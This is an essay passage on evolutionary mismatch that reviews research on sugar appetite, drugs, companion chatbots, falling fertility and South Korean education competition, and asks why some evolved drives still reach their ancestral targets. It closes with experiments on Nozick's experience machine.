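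The appetite for sugar depends on signals from the gut as well as taste. In *The Gut–Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (2020), Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they strongly preferred the sugar water. After an animal swallows sugar, cells in its gut send the brain a signal that artificial sweeteners don't trigger.

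Non-caloric sweeteners can satisfy the wish for a sweet taste, but they seem to leave hunger much as it was. Sandhya Chakravartti and colleagues reported in *Non-Caloric Sweetener Effects on Brain Appetite Regulation* (2025) that participants were hungrier after a drink containing the sweetener sucralose than after one containing sugar, but no hungrier than after plain water.

### Drugs and pornography

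Sweet food affects the brain's reward system through the tongue and gut, whereas cocaine acts on it directly by keeping the chemical messenger dopamine active for longer. In *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997), Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argue that pure drugs and syringes let people produce a signal of benefit without any benefit. They add that repeated use can make people want a drug more while enjoying it less. About 80,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2024.

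Many drugs, including nicotine, are poisons that plants evolved to deter animals from eating them, so it is odd that people find these drugs rewarding. In *Revealing the Paradox of Drug Reward in Human Evolution* (2008), Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein suggest a rival explanation. People may have evolved to seek small doses because the poisons kill parasites. If so, smoking would be an old habit that became dangerous in larger doses.

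Circumstances also affect who stays addicted. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home. The drug still acted on the brain the same way, but the men had left a war in which heroin was cheap and easy to find.

Like contraception, pornography separates sexual activity from reproduction, but it does so by providing sexual cues without a partner. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* treats pornography as a supernormal stimulus because it tends to surpass what people are likely to experience in real life. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

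Experiments have not consistently shown that exaggerated sexual images make men less attracted to their own partners. In a 1989 study by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, men who had looked at nude centrefolds said they felt less in love with their wives and girlfriends. *Does Exposure to Erotica Reduce Attraction and Love for Romantic Partners in Men?* (2017), by Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues, reports three larger versions of the experiment that did not find this effect. Surveys link pornography to lower satisfaction among men, though dissatisfied men may also watch more of it.

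### Social media and companion chatbots

Seeking approval online brings little practical help and may make people feel worse. Surveys often find that heavy users of social media are less happy, but unhappiness may also lead people to spend more time online. Researchers can rule out this explanation by paying randomly chosen people to stop using social media.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 Americans who left Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04, compared with leaving for only a week. These effects are real but very small, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if everyone's friends left too.

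Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. They respond at once and show interest in whatever the user says. These are good cues of friendship, but a chatbot can't bring food to a sick user or lend a car. The psychologist John Cacioppo argued that loneliness works somewhat like hunger, as an unpleasant feeling that pushes people to repair their relationships. If he was right, a chatbot that relieved loneliness could also weaken the motive to find friends.

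*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, surveyed more than a thousand users of the chatbot service Character.AI. People with fewer friends were more likely to use it for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower well-being. This evidence is correlational, so they may have turned to a chatbot because they already felt bad.

The same problem affects part of an experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so that finding is also correlational.

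Short experiments are more encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. The researchers measured loneliness soon after the conversation, when a substitute is likely to work best.

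The relief chatbots give from loneliness may not last. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot in Reducing Loneliness over Time?*, assigned about 300 new university students to exchange daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, message a supportive chatbot or write a short journal. After two weeks, those who had messaged a fellow student were less lonely, but the chatbot had helped no more than the journal.

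In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Over a month, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but became more attached to them, and their psychological and social health did not improve. This resembles the pattern Nesse and Berridge describe in drug use, though it is far less intense.

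Companion chatbots therefore seem able to trigger the drive for company without doing much to meet the need behind it. These experiments lasted only weeks, and many participants were not especially lonely. Nobody has yet shown that using a chatbot for years causes people to lose friends. For a housebound person, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all.

### Testing mismatch explanations

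Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists could always invent another story about what a trait was for. Mismatch explanations make this even easier, because a researcher can say that any harmful behaviour must once have been useful. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* openly derives opposite predictions from one modern change. People who choose partners without their relatives' influence might be less satisfied, because they lose good advice, or more satisfied, because they compromise less on what they want. Neither result is evidence for a mismatch explanation if the opposite result would also have counted as support.

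In *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* (2018), Norman Li, Mark van Vugt and Stephen Colarelli say that a mismatch explanation must identify an evolved mechanism, explain how its input has changed, and show that the mechanism now produces harmful behaviour as a result. The input may have become more abundant or more intense, or it may no longer predict survival and reproduction as it used to. These requirements are a useful start, but each part of the explanation can still be guesswork. To be testable, the explanation should also predict what happens when researchers change the input, and its prediction should differ from those of rival explanations.

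The explanation of overeating is fairly well supported. Trials support its prediction that people will eat less if their food is harder to chew or less energy-dense. Its details can still be wrong. *Evolutionary mismatch between stomach capacity and modern diets* claims that sedentary life has reduced energy expenditure far below ancestral norms, but McGrosky and colleagues found only a small difference.

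A correlation between modern habits and poor health is weaker evidence. *Mind the gap* offers a questionnaire that measures how far someone's lifestyle departs from ancestral conditions. But illness or depression may lead someone to stay indoors and eat convenience food, so a high score could be a result of poor health as well as a cause.

### Dieting, taxes and appetite-suppressing drugs

Many people notice that an appetite is harming them and try to control it, most commonly by dieting, which often fails. According to *Obesity*, brain areas that regulate weight often override the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep to a diet. Priya Sumithran and colleagues found in *Long-Term Persistence of Hormonal Adaptations to Weight Loss* (2011) that dieters were still hungrier a year after losing weight and their appetite hormones had not returned to normal.

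Taxes can change the food instead. Britain announced a levy on sugary drinks in 2016 and introduced it in 2018. *Impact of the Announcement and Implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2020) found that the share of drinks with enough sugar to be subject to the levy fell from 49% to 15%, as manufacturers changed their recipes. People could still enjoy sweet drinks but got less sugar from them.

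Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy, weakens appetite by imitating a gut hormone that signals fullness. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), John Wilding and colleagues reported that people taking it lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2% on a placebo. Participants regained two thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping. In a small 2025 trial, Christian Hendershot and colleagues found that semaglutide also reduced craving for alcohol in people who drank too much.

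The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have wants about their own wants. For example, an addict may crave heroin and wish he didn't. By late 2025, about one in eight American adults told the research organisation KFF that they were taking semaglutide or a similar drug, some of them for diabetes. Hardly anyone seeks medical help to care less about their children, but people who take these drugs to lose weight are choosing to want food less, which is good evidence that they don't endorse the full strength of their appetite.

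People may reject an appetite only because of its results. Someone who switches to diet cola still likes sweetness and is only avoiding the sugar. The wish to be thin may also come from another evolved drive, such as status seeking, so choosing to eat less doesn't prove that reason has overruled instinct.

People's use of social media can also misrepresent what they want, because quitting alone would leave them worse off than staying. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave.

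## Wanting children and having fewer of them

Contraception provides sex without a baby, much as diet cola provides sweetness without sugar, but it matters far more for evolution because selection works through reproduction. People in rich, safe countries could feed and house more children than almost any of their ancestors could, but they have fewer. In *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, Lam (2003) suggests there may be no bigger challenge for any theory of fertility than explaining why births fell so far as living standards rose. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), evolutionary biologists took up the problem after Daniel Vining pointed out in 1986 that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children. Low fertility is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks evolved motivations survived industrialization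 well.

### Sex, babies and care

People want sex, want to have children, and want to look after the children they have. Among our ancestors, the desire for sex would have produced plenty of babies even in couples who gave no thought to parenthood. The baby's face and cries, and months of contact with it, then made its parents want to care for it.

Contraception lets people have sex without pregnancy, but parents still become attached to the children they have. People who use contraception have to decide to have a child before there is a baby to respond to, so the number of births depends much more on how strongly people want children in advance.

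Robert Wright argued in *The Moral Animal* (1994) that the wish for children is fairly weak. In his view, selection made people love sex and then love the resulting children, without giving them an overwhelming desire to have children. In a 2010 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that most women, and a majority of men, admit to some "baby fever". He also pointed out that God promises Abraham in Genesis as many descendants as there are stars, which would have been an odd promise if people didn't want descendants. One reader asked why so many people use contraception if they want children so much. The simplest answer is that most people want children, but not very many.

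Fertility treatment is better evidence than Genesis that people want children for their own sake. In vitro fertilization is expensive and often unpleasant, and it involves no sex, yet it has led to more than ten million births since 1978. But Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* (2020) that nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide between 2015 and 2019 were unintended, and that about three in five of those ended in abortion. Many people therefore still become parents without planning to. Better contraception would reduce their number. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026), a news release from the United Nations' reproductive health agency, reports that falling teenage birth rates have contributed significantly to the worldwide decline in fertility.

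Modern contraceptives can't explain the whole decline, because it began long before them. French couples started having smaller families in the late eighteenth century, mostly by using withdrawal, and birth rates in England roughly halved between the 1870s and the 1930s. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), Lant Pritchett found that about 90% of the differences in fertility between developing countries corresponded to differences in how many children women said they wanted. Access to contraceptives explained very little of the rest. Women may adjust the number they say they want to the number they already have, but the history of France and England also suggests that couples who want small families can find ways to have them.

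### How far births have fallen

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the current birth rates for each age. UN News (2026) reports that the world rate fell from around five in the 1950s and 1960s to just above two in 2024, and that 55% of countries and areas are now below 2.1, the level usually considered enough to keep a population stable.

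Global fertility may have just fallen below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who calculate that the global rate is at most 2.19 in 2026, compared with the United Nations projection of 2.23. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, because child mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is small enough to be a measurement error.

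Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Tunisia's rate was 1.45 births per woman in 2024, similar to the 1.374 that Vedomosti's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports for Russia in December 2025. Sub-Saharan Africa is still an exception, with close to four births per woman according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026).

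South Korea had the world's lowest national fertility rate in 2023, at 0.72. The rate has since recovered a little, to a final figure of 0.80 for 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Births rose partly because there are more people in their thirties, though that alone would not raise the rate per woman much. More couples had also married, but marriages were 11.7% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier, so the recovery may not last.

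The total fertility rate can also understate how many children women will eventually have. If women postpone births from this year to next, this year's rate falls even if they eventually have just as many children. Korean mothers now have their first child at 33.2 on average. Between 2020 and 2025, the birth rate among women aged 25 to 29 fell by almost a third, while the rate among those aged 35 to 39 rose by almost a quarter. Some Korean births have therefore moved to later ages, but women who start at 33 have less time for a second or third child.

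### How many children people want

In a 2024 government survey, Koreans said they would ideally have 1.89 children on average, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. That is more than twice the country's fertility rate. Someone who names two children may be describing a nice family in general rather than their own plans, but Koreans clearly haven't come to regard childlessness as the ideal.

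UNFPA surveyed more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Two children was the most common ideal in most regions. Among respondents aged 35 to 39 who had no children, 79% of the men and 72% of the women still wanted to become parents. The most common reason for wanting children was the joy they bring. People most often cited money, work and housing as reasons for not having them. About a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. The survey reached only people with internet access, and UNFPA says it is not statistically representative.

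Older people can say whether they had as many children as they wanted. In an earlier UNFPA survey in 14 countries, summarized by the advocacy group Population Connection in *The “real fertility crisis”?*, 38% of respondents aged 50 and over had the number of children they considered ideal, and 31% had fewer. Some parents may have lowered their ideal to match the family they had, which would make the real shortfall larger.

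A growing number of Americans want no children. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal used a national survey of family life to sort people without children into those who don't want any, those who want them but can't have them, those who plan to have them and those who are unsure. Michigan State University (2025) reports that among people without children, the share who never want them rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2023, while the share who plan to have them fell from 79% to 59%.

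These are percentages of non-parents, who were aged 15 to 44, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *More Americans are choosing to live a childfree life, study finds*. If half of all people that age have no children, 29% of non-parents is about 15% of the age group. An earlier survey by the same researchers, which they describe in The Conversation's *More than 1 in 5 US adults don’t want children*, found that about 22% of all adults in Michigan didn't want children.

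Later parenthood is unlikely to explain the rise. Most people who put off having children want them, and they stay among the non-parents for longer, so delay should have lowered the share of non-parents who want none. Some of the teenagers and twenty-year-olds in the survey will change their minds, but that was also true in 2002.

Fertility can fall well below two even if two remains the usual family size. Suppose that, out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 15 have one, 45 have two and 30 have three. They have 195 children, or 1.95 each. If instead 20 have none, 20 have one, 45 have two and 15 have three, the average is only 1.55, although two is still by far the most common number. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have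 none. This is, as they say, a conjecture, but it would explain how fertility could fall so far without most people giving up the wish for a family.

### Surviving children per woman

Births alone exaggerate how much family size has fallen, because many children used to die young. Gillian Bentley, Tony Goldberg and Grażyna Jasieńska compared 57 traditional societies in *The Fertility of Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Traditional Societies* (1993) and found that forager women had an average of 5.6 births. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated that about 57% of forager children lived to the age of 15. Multiplying the two figures gives about 3.2 surviving children per woman.

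Sweden has kept national population statistics since 1749, when most Swedes worked on the land, so its records allow a comparison with farmers. In the second half of the eighteenth century, Swedish women averaged roughly 4.5 births, and about 60% of children reached 15.

| Population | Births per woman | Share surviving to 15 | Surviving children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, average of recorded groups | 5.6 | 57% | 3.2 |
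| Sweden, 1750–1800 | about 4.5 | about 60% | 2.7 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 0.80 | over 99% | 0.8 |

The Korean figure is one seventh of the forager average for births, but one quarter of the average for surviving children. The gap is probably smaller still when compared with the more distant past. If forager populations had grown by half in every generation, a thousand people would have had more than 600 billion descendants after fifty generations. Gurven and Raziel Davison argue in *Periodic Catastrophes over Human Evolutionary History Are Necessary to Explain the Forager Population Paradox* (2019) that occasional disasters must have cancelled out the growth that occurred in better times. Over the long run, the average woman can have had only slightly more than two children who lived to reproduce.

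A country with 1.8 children per woman is therefore not very far below the ancestral average, but South Korea is very far below it. If its 2025 rate continued, 100 people would have about 40 children and 16 grandchildren. Selection also favours people who leave more descendants than others around them. A forager couple who raised two children in a famine may have done as well as anyone could. A Korean couple with one child could nearly always keep three alive.

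### Birth control before contraception

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that people have always limited their families. He is replying to proponents of the drift claim, who often treat contraception as the point when human behaviour departed from what selection had favoured. In his view, people evolved a desire for children along with many other desires, and weigh them against one another according to circumstances. He argues that foragers prefer smaller families than farmers do because children are a burden to foragers and an asset to farmers. Following a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, he adds that modern life may resemble foraging in this respect, and that small families may be a normal response to it.

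Sotala is right that limiting births is an old practice. Foragers sometimes did it by killing newborns or leaving them to die. Among the Ayoreo, 54 of the 141 births Bugos and McCarthy recorded ended in infanticide. According to an account Sotala quotes, the Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Farmers had other methods. Swedish women had fewer births than the average forager largely because they married in their mid-twenties or later, and some never married.

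The evidence that foragers kept their families small is much weaker. In Bentley and colleagues' comparison, intensive farmers had 6.6 births on average, only one more than foragers. Forager groups also varied a great deal. In *Demography of the Dobe !Kung* (1979), Nancy Howell found that !Kung women who had finished having children had borne 4.7 on average. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado reported in *Ache Life History* (1996) that Ache women had about eight children when they still lived in the forest. At the average forager survival rate, a !Kung woman would have 2.7 surviving children and an Ache woman 4.6.

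The Ache are an awkward example for Sotala because he quotes an estimate that they killed about a fifth of their children. Many of the victims were orphans whom other adults did not want to feed, and Ache families were still large. Infanticide was rare among the !Kung, who had much smaller families. Howell recorded six cases in 500 births.

The !Kung had few children mainly because their births were about four years apart. Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman found in *Nursing Frequency, Gonadal Function, and Birth Spacing Among !Kung Hunter-Gatherers* (1980) that mothers nursed their babies several times an hour, which suppresses ovulation. A woman could therefore go years without conceiving, whether or not she wanted another child. Sexually transmitted infections may also have made some women infertile. Low fertility in a foraging group is not in itself evidence that people preferred small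 families.

Spacing births could even increase how many children survived. A !Kung mother carried her youngest child on long trips to gather food, so having a second small child made her load much heavier. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that mothers carried children for longer where there were more predators, and so conceived again later. In *Bushman Birth Spacing* (1986), Nicholas Blurton Jones estimated that women who gave birth about every four years raised the most children, because more babies died when births were closer together. Later researchers found little sign of this trade-off in other !Kung data. If Blurton Jones was right, long gaps between births increased fitness, whereas a couple in Seoul who stop at one healthy child are probably not increasing theirs.

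Infanticide also happens later than contraception. A woman who kills a newborn has already gone through a pregnancy, and the baby's face and cries would have discouraged many women from doing it. A woman who takes a pill has no baby in front of her, and gives up only the child she might have had. Contraception therefore made the old practice of limiting family size far easier.

Sotala also cites the Michigan survey as evidence that 78% of people either have or want children, which slightly overstates the result because some of the 78% were undecided. His main point still holds, since most people evidently do want children and have always wanted other things as well. The forager data count only against his suggestion that modern family sizes are a return to an earlier pattern, because no forager average in these studies is close to one or two births per woman.

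### Fewer, better-equipped children

A parent with the most babies doesn't always leave the most descendants. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace explains that a creature reproducing at the maximum rate would fail in the real world, because parents have limited resources to divide among their offspring.

Children benefited from smaller families in some places during the fertility decline. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* found that short parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to stop having children early. Their children grew up taller on average than the children of parents who did not stop early. Height is a reasonable measure of how well a child was fed, but taller children don't necessarily leave more descendants.

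*When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses Finnish parish records from before modern medicine to compare landless and landowning families. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to the number of grandchildren because fewer of the children survived to reproduce. Landowning families also lost more children when they had more births, but their surviving children went on to have larger families, which made up for the losses. Having many children therefore seems to have done little to reduce prosperous parents' reproductive success in the long run.

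Some theorists have nonetheless argued that having fewer children today might leave a person with more descendants several generations later, because each child inherits more money and education and passes these on. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The study used official registers to trace almost everyone's descendants up to the end of 2009.

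The people in the Uppsala study came from families with 3.2 children on average. Those from small families did better at school and earned more. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower and were much less likely to go to university. The benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents had a high social position. It lasted for generations but shrank. The original parents' family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

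None of this led to more descendants. Children in large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but a small family did not improve the survival, marriage or fertility of later generations. If anything, people from large families left slightly more descendants.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the fitness of each person born at the hospital. For each of the person's living descendants, they multiplied the number of children the descendant could still expect by how closely the two were related. A 20-year-old granddaughter who could expect 1.8 children would add 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, while a 70-year-old son would add nothing because he was unlikely to have any more children. The researchers then added up these contributions and compared each person's total with their number of children.

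Estimated fitness rose with family size in a nearly straight line over the whole range, for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If a moderate family were best, it would have leveled off or fallen in larger families. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far fewer than would have maximized fitness. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, so counting someone's children is a fairly good guide to their long-term reproductive success in such a society.

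The study can't show exactly what would have happened if a particular couple had had one more child, because people who had many children may also have been healthier or keener on family life, and passed these qualities on. Its estimates also assume that birth and death rates stay at 2009 levels. Sweden's welfare state may protect children in large families from harm they would suffer elsewhere, although Goodman and colleagues note that studies of shorter periods in other rich countries gave similar results.

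James Boone and Karen Kessler raised a more basic objection in *More Status or More Children?* (1999), arguing that status might increase reproductive success only in rare disasters. If a famine every few centuries killed most poor families and spared most rich ones, a small, wealthy family could eventually leave more descendants. Sweden had no such disaster between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala data can't rule this out. But the theory then relies on a catastrophe that may never come to explain present-day behaviour. Until one comes, the evidence suggests that small families improve children's lives but reduce their parents' fitness.

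### Competition over schooling in South Korea

An explanation proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan in 1996 fits the Uppsala results. In the ancestral past, wealth and status reliably helped people's children survive and reproduce. Selection therefore favoured parents who sought wealth and status, and who had fewer children when having more would have put those advantages at risk. Modern economies reward education so well that parents can keep spending on each child long after the spending stops affecting whether that child survives or has children. On this account, the drives to gain status and to care for children can together keep families small.

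Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum modelled this kind of competition in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (2024). They assumed that parents care both how good their child's education is and how it compares with other children's. Many Korean children attend private lessons in the evenings and at weekends. When one family pays for more lessons, everyone else's children fall behind, and their parents have a reason to pay more too.

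Suppose a couple can afford $1,200 a month for lessons and want their children to keep up with their classmates. If other parents spend $400 a month on each child, the couple can afford three children. If other parents spend $800, they can afford only one. They might happily have had a larger family if everyone had spent less, but no family can lower everyone's spending alone.

Kim, Tertilt and Yum adjusted the model to match Korean data on income, education spending and family size, and then removed the concern about other people's children. Fertility rose by 28%, and childlessness in the poorest fifth of households fell from 5% to less than 1%. The best policy for the current generation combined a 22% tax on private education with moderate payments to parents. It raised fertility by about 11% and cut education spending by 39%, though later generations might be worse off because they would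 be less educated.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions about what parents want, and nobody has tested them by removing the competition. Even if they are right, competition over schooling explains only part of Korea's low fertility. A 28% increase on the 2025 rate of 0.80 would bring it to about 1.02, less than half the replacement level. The model also can't readily explain why births fell steeply in places such as Colombia or Iran, where spending on private lessons is much lower. Korea's recent recovery shows the rate can rise while the competition continues, at least for a few years.

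### Inherited differences in fertility

Selection could eventually raise fertility again if the people who still have large families pass on the tendency. Jason Collins argued in a comment on Caplan's post that people with "baby fever" would come to dominate the population if the trait was heritable. He and Lionel Page later developed the argument in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019). If 5% of a population had four children per couple, everyone else had 1.5, and children always followed their parents, the two groups would be equal in size after three generations. Real children resemble their parents much less closely, and part of the resemblance comes from religion and upbringing, which children can abandon. The effects of genes also change. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen found in *Is Fertility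 Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999) that genetic influence on fertility among Danish twins varied considerably between generations. In *Hidden Heritability Due to Heterogeneity Across Seven Populations* (2017), Felix Tropf and colleagues found that genes linked to having more children in one country or period often had different effects in another. A gene that raises fertility today may do so by making people careless with contraception, and would lose that advantage if a better method came along. Selection may therefore push fertility up, but over a few generations changes in culture and technology could easily outweigh it.

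## What distinguishes the drives that carried over from those that did not

Nearly everyone in an industrial society still likes sweet food, and most people still want children and love the ones they have. Evolved drives rarely disappear, so persistence alone can't explain why parental care still serves its evolved function while the appetite for sugar often doesn't. The table compares seven drives and lists what each probably targeted among our ancestors.

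| Drive and target | Drive strength | Target success | Fitness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental care: a child who survives and can cope | High; mothers' recorded childcare time nearly doubled from 1965 to 2012 | High, with much help from medicine | Basic care still essential; extra spending seems to add little |
| Kin loyalty: relatives who get through hard times and raise children | High for close family, weaker for distant kin | Fairly high; jobs and bequests help relatives, though few need them to survive | Probably small, but unmeasured |
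| Status: respect and the help it brings | High | High among colleagues and neighbours, low online | Richer Swedish men have more children; the cost of competing is unknown |
| Fairness: lasting partnerships without exploitation | Moderate; gives way when a refusal costs a month's pay | High among people who meet again; strangers rely on courts and reviews | Unknown |
| Empathy: help for children, relatives and companions | Uneven; fades with large numbers of victims | Mixed; people favour those close to them but also spend heavily on pets | Unknown |
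| Appetite: a well-nourished body | High | Low where rich food is cheap; people avoid hunger but often become obese | No clear loss; stouter women in Framingham had slightly more children |
| Wish for children: offspring who grow up | Moderate; two is the usual ideal | Very low in South Korea, closer to the ancestral average elsewhere | Low for small families |

The drives differ most in how well they still reach their ancestral targets. Most of them are strong, and nobody knows enough about their fitness effects to rank them. Parental care, loyalty to close family, status seeking, and fairness among people who deal with one another regularly still reach their targets well. Appetite and the wish for children do so badly, since people eat too much and have few children. Empathy is the hardest to rate, because a donation to famine victims abroad misses the ancestral target, but the donor is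 unlikely to consider it a failure.

### What a drive evolved for and what triggers it now

A drive can start to respond to the wrong things even if nothing inside the person has changed. *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* (Sperber and Hirschfeld, 2004) describes the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms that each respond to anything meeting certain conditions. A mechanism's proper domain is the set of things it evolved to deal with, and its actual domain is everything that now meets its conditions.

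Many birds avoid wasps, which are dangerous to eat, and recognise them by their black and yellow stripes. Hoverflies are good food for these birds, but they have evolved similar stripes, so the birds avoid them too. Wasps are the proper domain of the birds' wasp detector, while its actual domain also includes hoverflies. The two domains rarely match exactly because the conditions that activate a mechanism pick out the right things only imperfectly (Sperber 2005, *Modularity and relevance*). A snake detector, for example, can respond to a piece of wood that looks like a snake and miss a snake that looks like a piece of wood.

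People widen the gap by making things that trigger one another's mechanisms. A mask triggers face recognition without being a face, whereas make-up alters a real face to look younger or healthier. Modern food includes both kinds. Diet cola is like the mask because it tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. A soft, fatty burger is more like a face with make-up, since it is real food with some of its attractive features exaggerated.

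Sperber and Hirschfeld acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether the human mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms. Even if it doesn't, the distinction between what a drive evolved to respond to and what it responds to now is useful, because any drive that relies on cues can respond to the wrong thing. It can also fail to respond when it should. A man may feel little for a brother who grew up in another household, because the usual cues of kinship were missing.

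The distinction is less useful for explaining low fertility. Contraception lets people weigh their wish for children against everything else they want, rather than redirecting that wish toward a substitute. Any explanation of which drives carried over also has to account for this kind of failure.

### Learned objects

A drive might be more likely to remain robust through change if it attaches to something people learn about rather than to a fixed sensation. Tyre thinks people seek status by pursuing a learned concept of it, while Byrnes thinks they learn what wins approval. In either case, they can switch from seeking status through hunting to seeking it through citation counts within a lifetime. Parents also become attached to a particular child, and they still care after the child has lost its infantile features. Sweetness, by contrast, is the same sensation whether it comes from fruit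 or a soft drink.

But learning can also lead people away from a drive's original target. Someone who spends years on a video game that nobody else plays has learned to value the score, and cat owners bond with a particular cat. Even the appetite for sugar involves learning, since mice came to prefer a sugary drink over another only after trying both.

Drives that respond to simple cues can also persist if the cues remain reliable. The cues people use to recognize siblings are still reliable in most homes, so loyalty to brothers and sisters has survived without needing to attach to anything new.

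### Feedback from the target

Parents can see when a remedy has failed, and a man who cheats a colleague soon finds that the colleague won't help him. But someone who overeats feels satisfied that evening and may develop diabetes twenty years later. A couple who decide against a third child get no immediate feedback on that decision. They may come to regret it, but often too late to change it.

Prompt feedback, however, seems to help only if it affects whether the person feels satisfied. A heavy drinker has a hangover the next morning and may drink again that night. Dieters can weigh themselves every day and still be hungry.

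The idea therefore works better in a narrower form, in which a drive stays on target if people can perceive the target and remain dissatisfied until they reach it. Parents keep worrying until a sick child is well, whereas hunger fades once someone feels full, even if the meal was unhealthy. This version fits parental care and appetite better than the idea about learning does, but it is close to circular, because it nearly reduces to the claim that people reach a target when it is what they want. To avoid this, researchers would have to establish what ends the wanting before they examined how well the drive performs today.

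### Substitutes and the experience machine

Some drives may have carried over because no easy substitute satisfies them. The blogger dynomight suggests in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that television and other substitutes partly explain why adults don't make more friends. A reader replied that people seem to resist substitutes for the things that matter most. The reader argued that most people would happily eat calorie-free sweets but would be horrified by the idea of raising a fake child.

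In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a more extreme substitute, a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, without their realising that none of it was real. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. Many philosophers took such reactions as proof that people value more than how their lives feel.

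Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose to return to it. That result is weak evidence of how much people value reality, because hardly anyone would choose prison over a normal life. In a better test, he told students only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% preferred to stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he makes the same case and adds that people may also want to avoid risk.

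Weijers tried to reduce this reluctance by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 55% of participants then chose the machine. Reality evidently matters less to people than Nozick's original question suggested.

But anyone who leaves a familiar life also loses the people in it. Weijers (2018) tested how much this matters and reported the results in a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked 140 Americans about a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into separate machines. In that group, 68% would accept, although their company would still be simulated. Many people who refuse the machine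 therefore seem to do so because they don't want to leave particular people.

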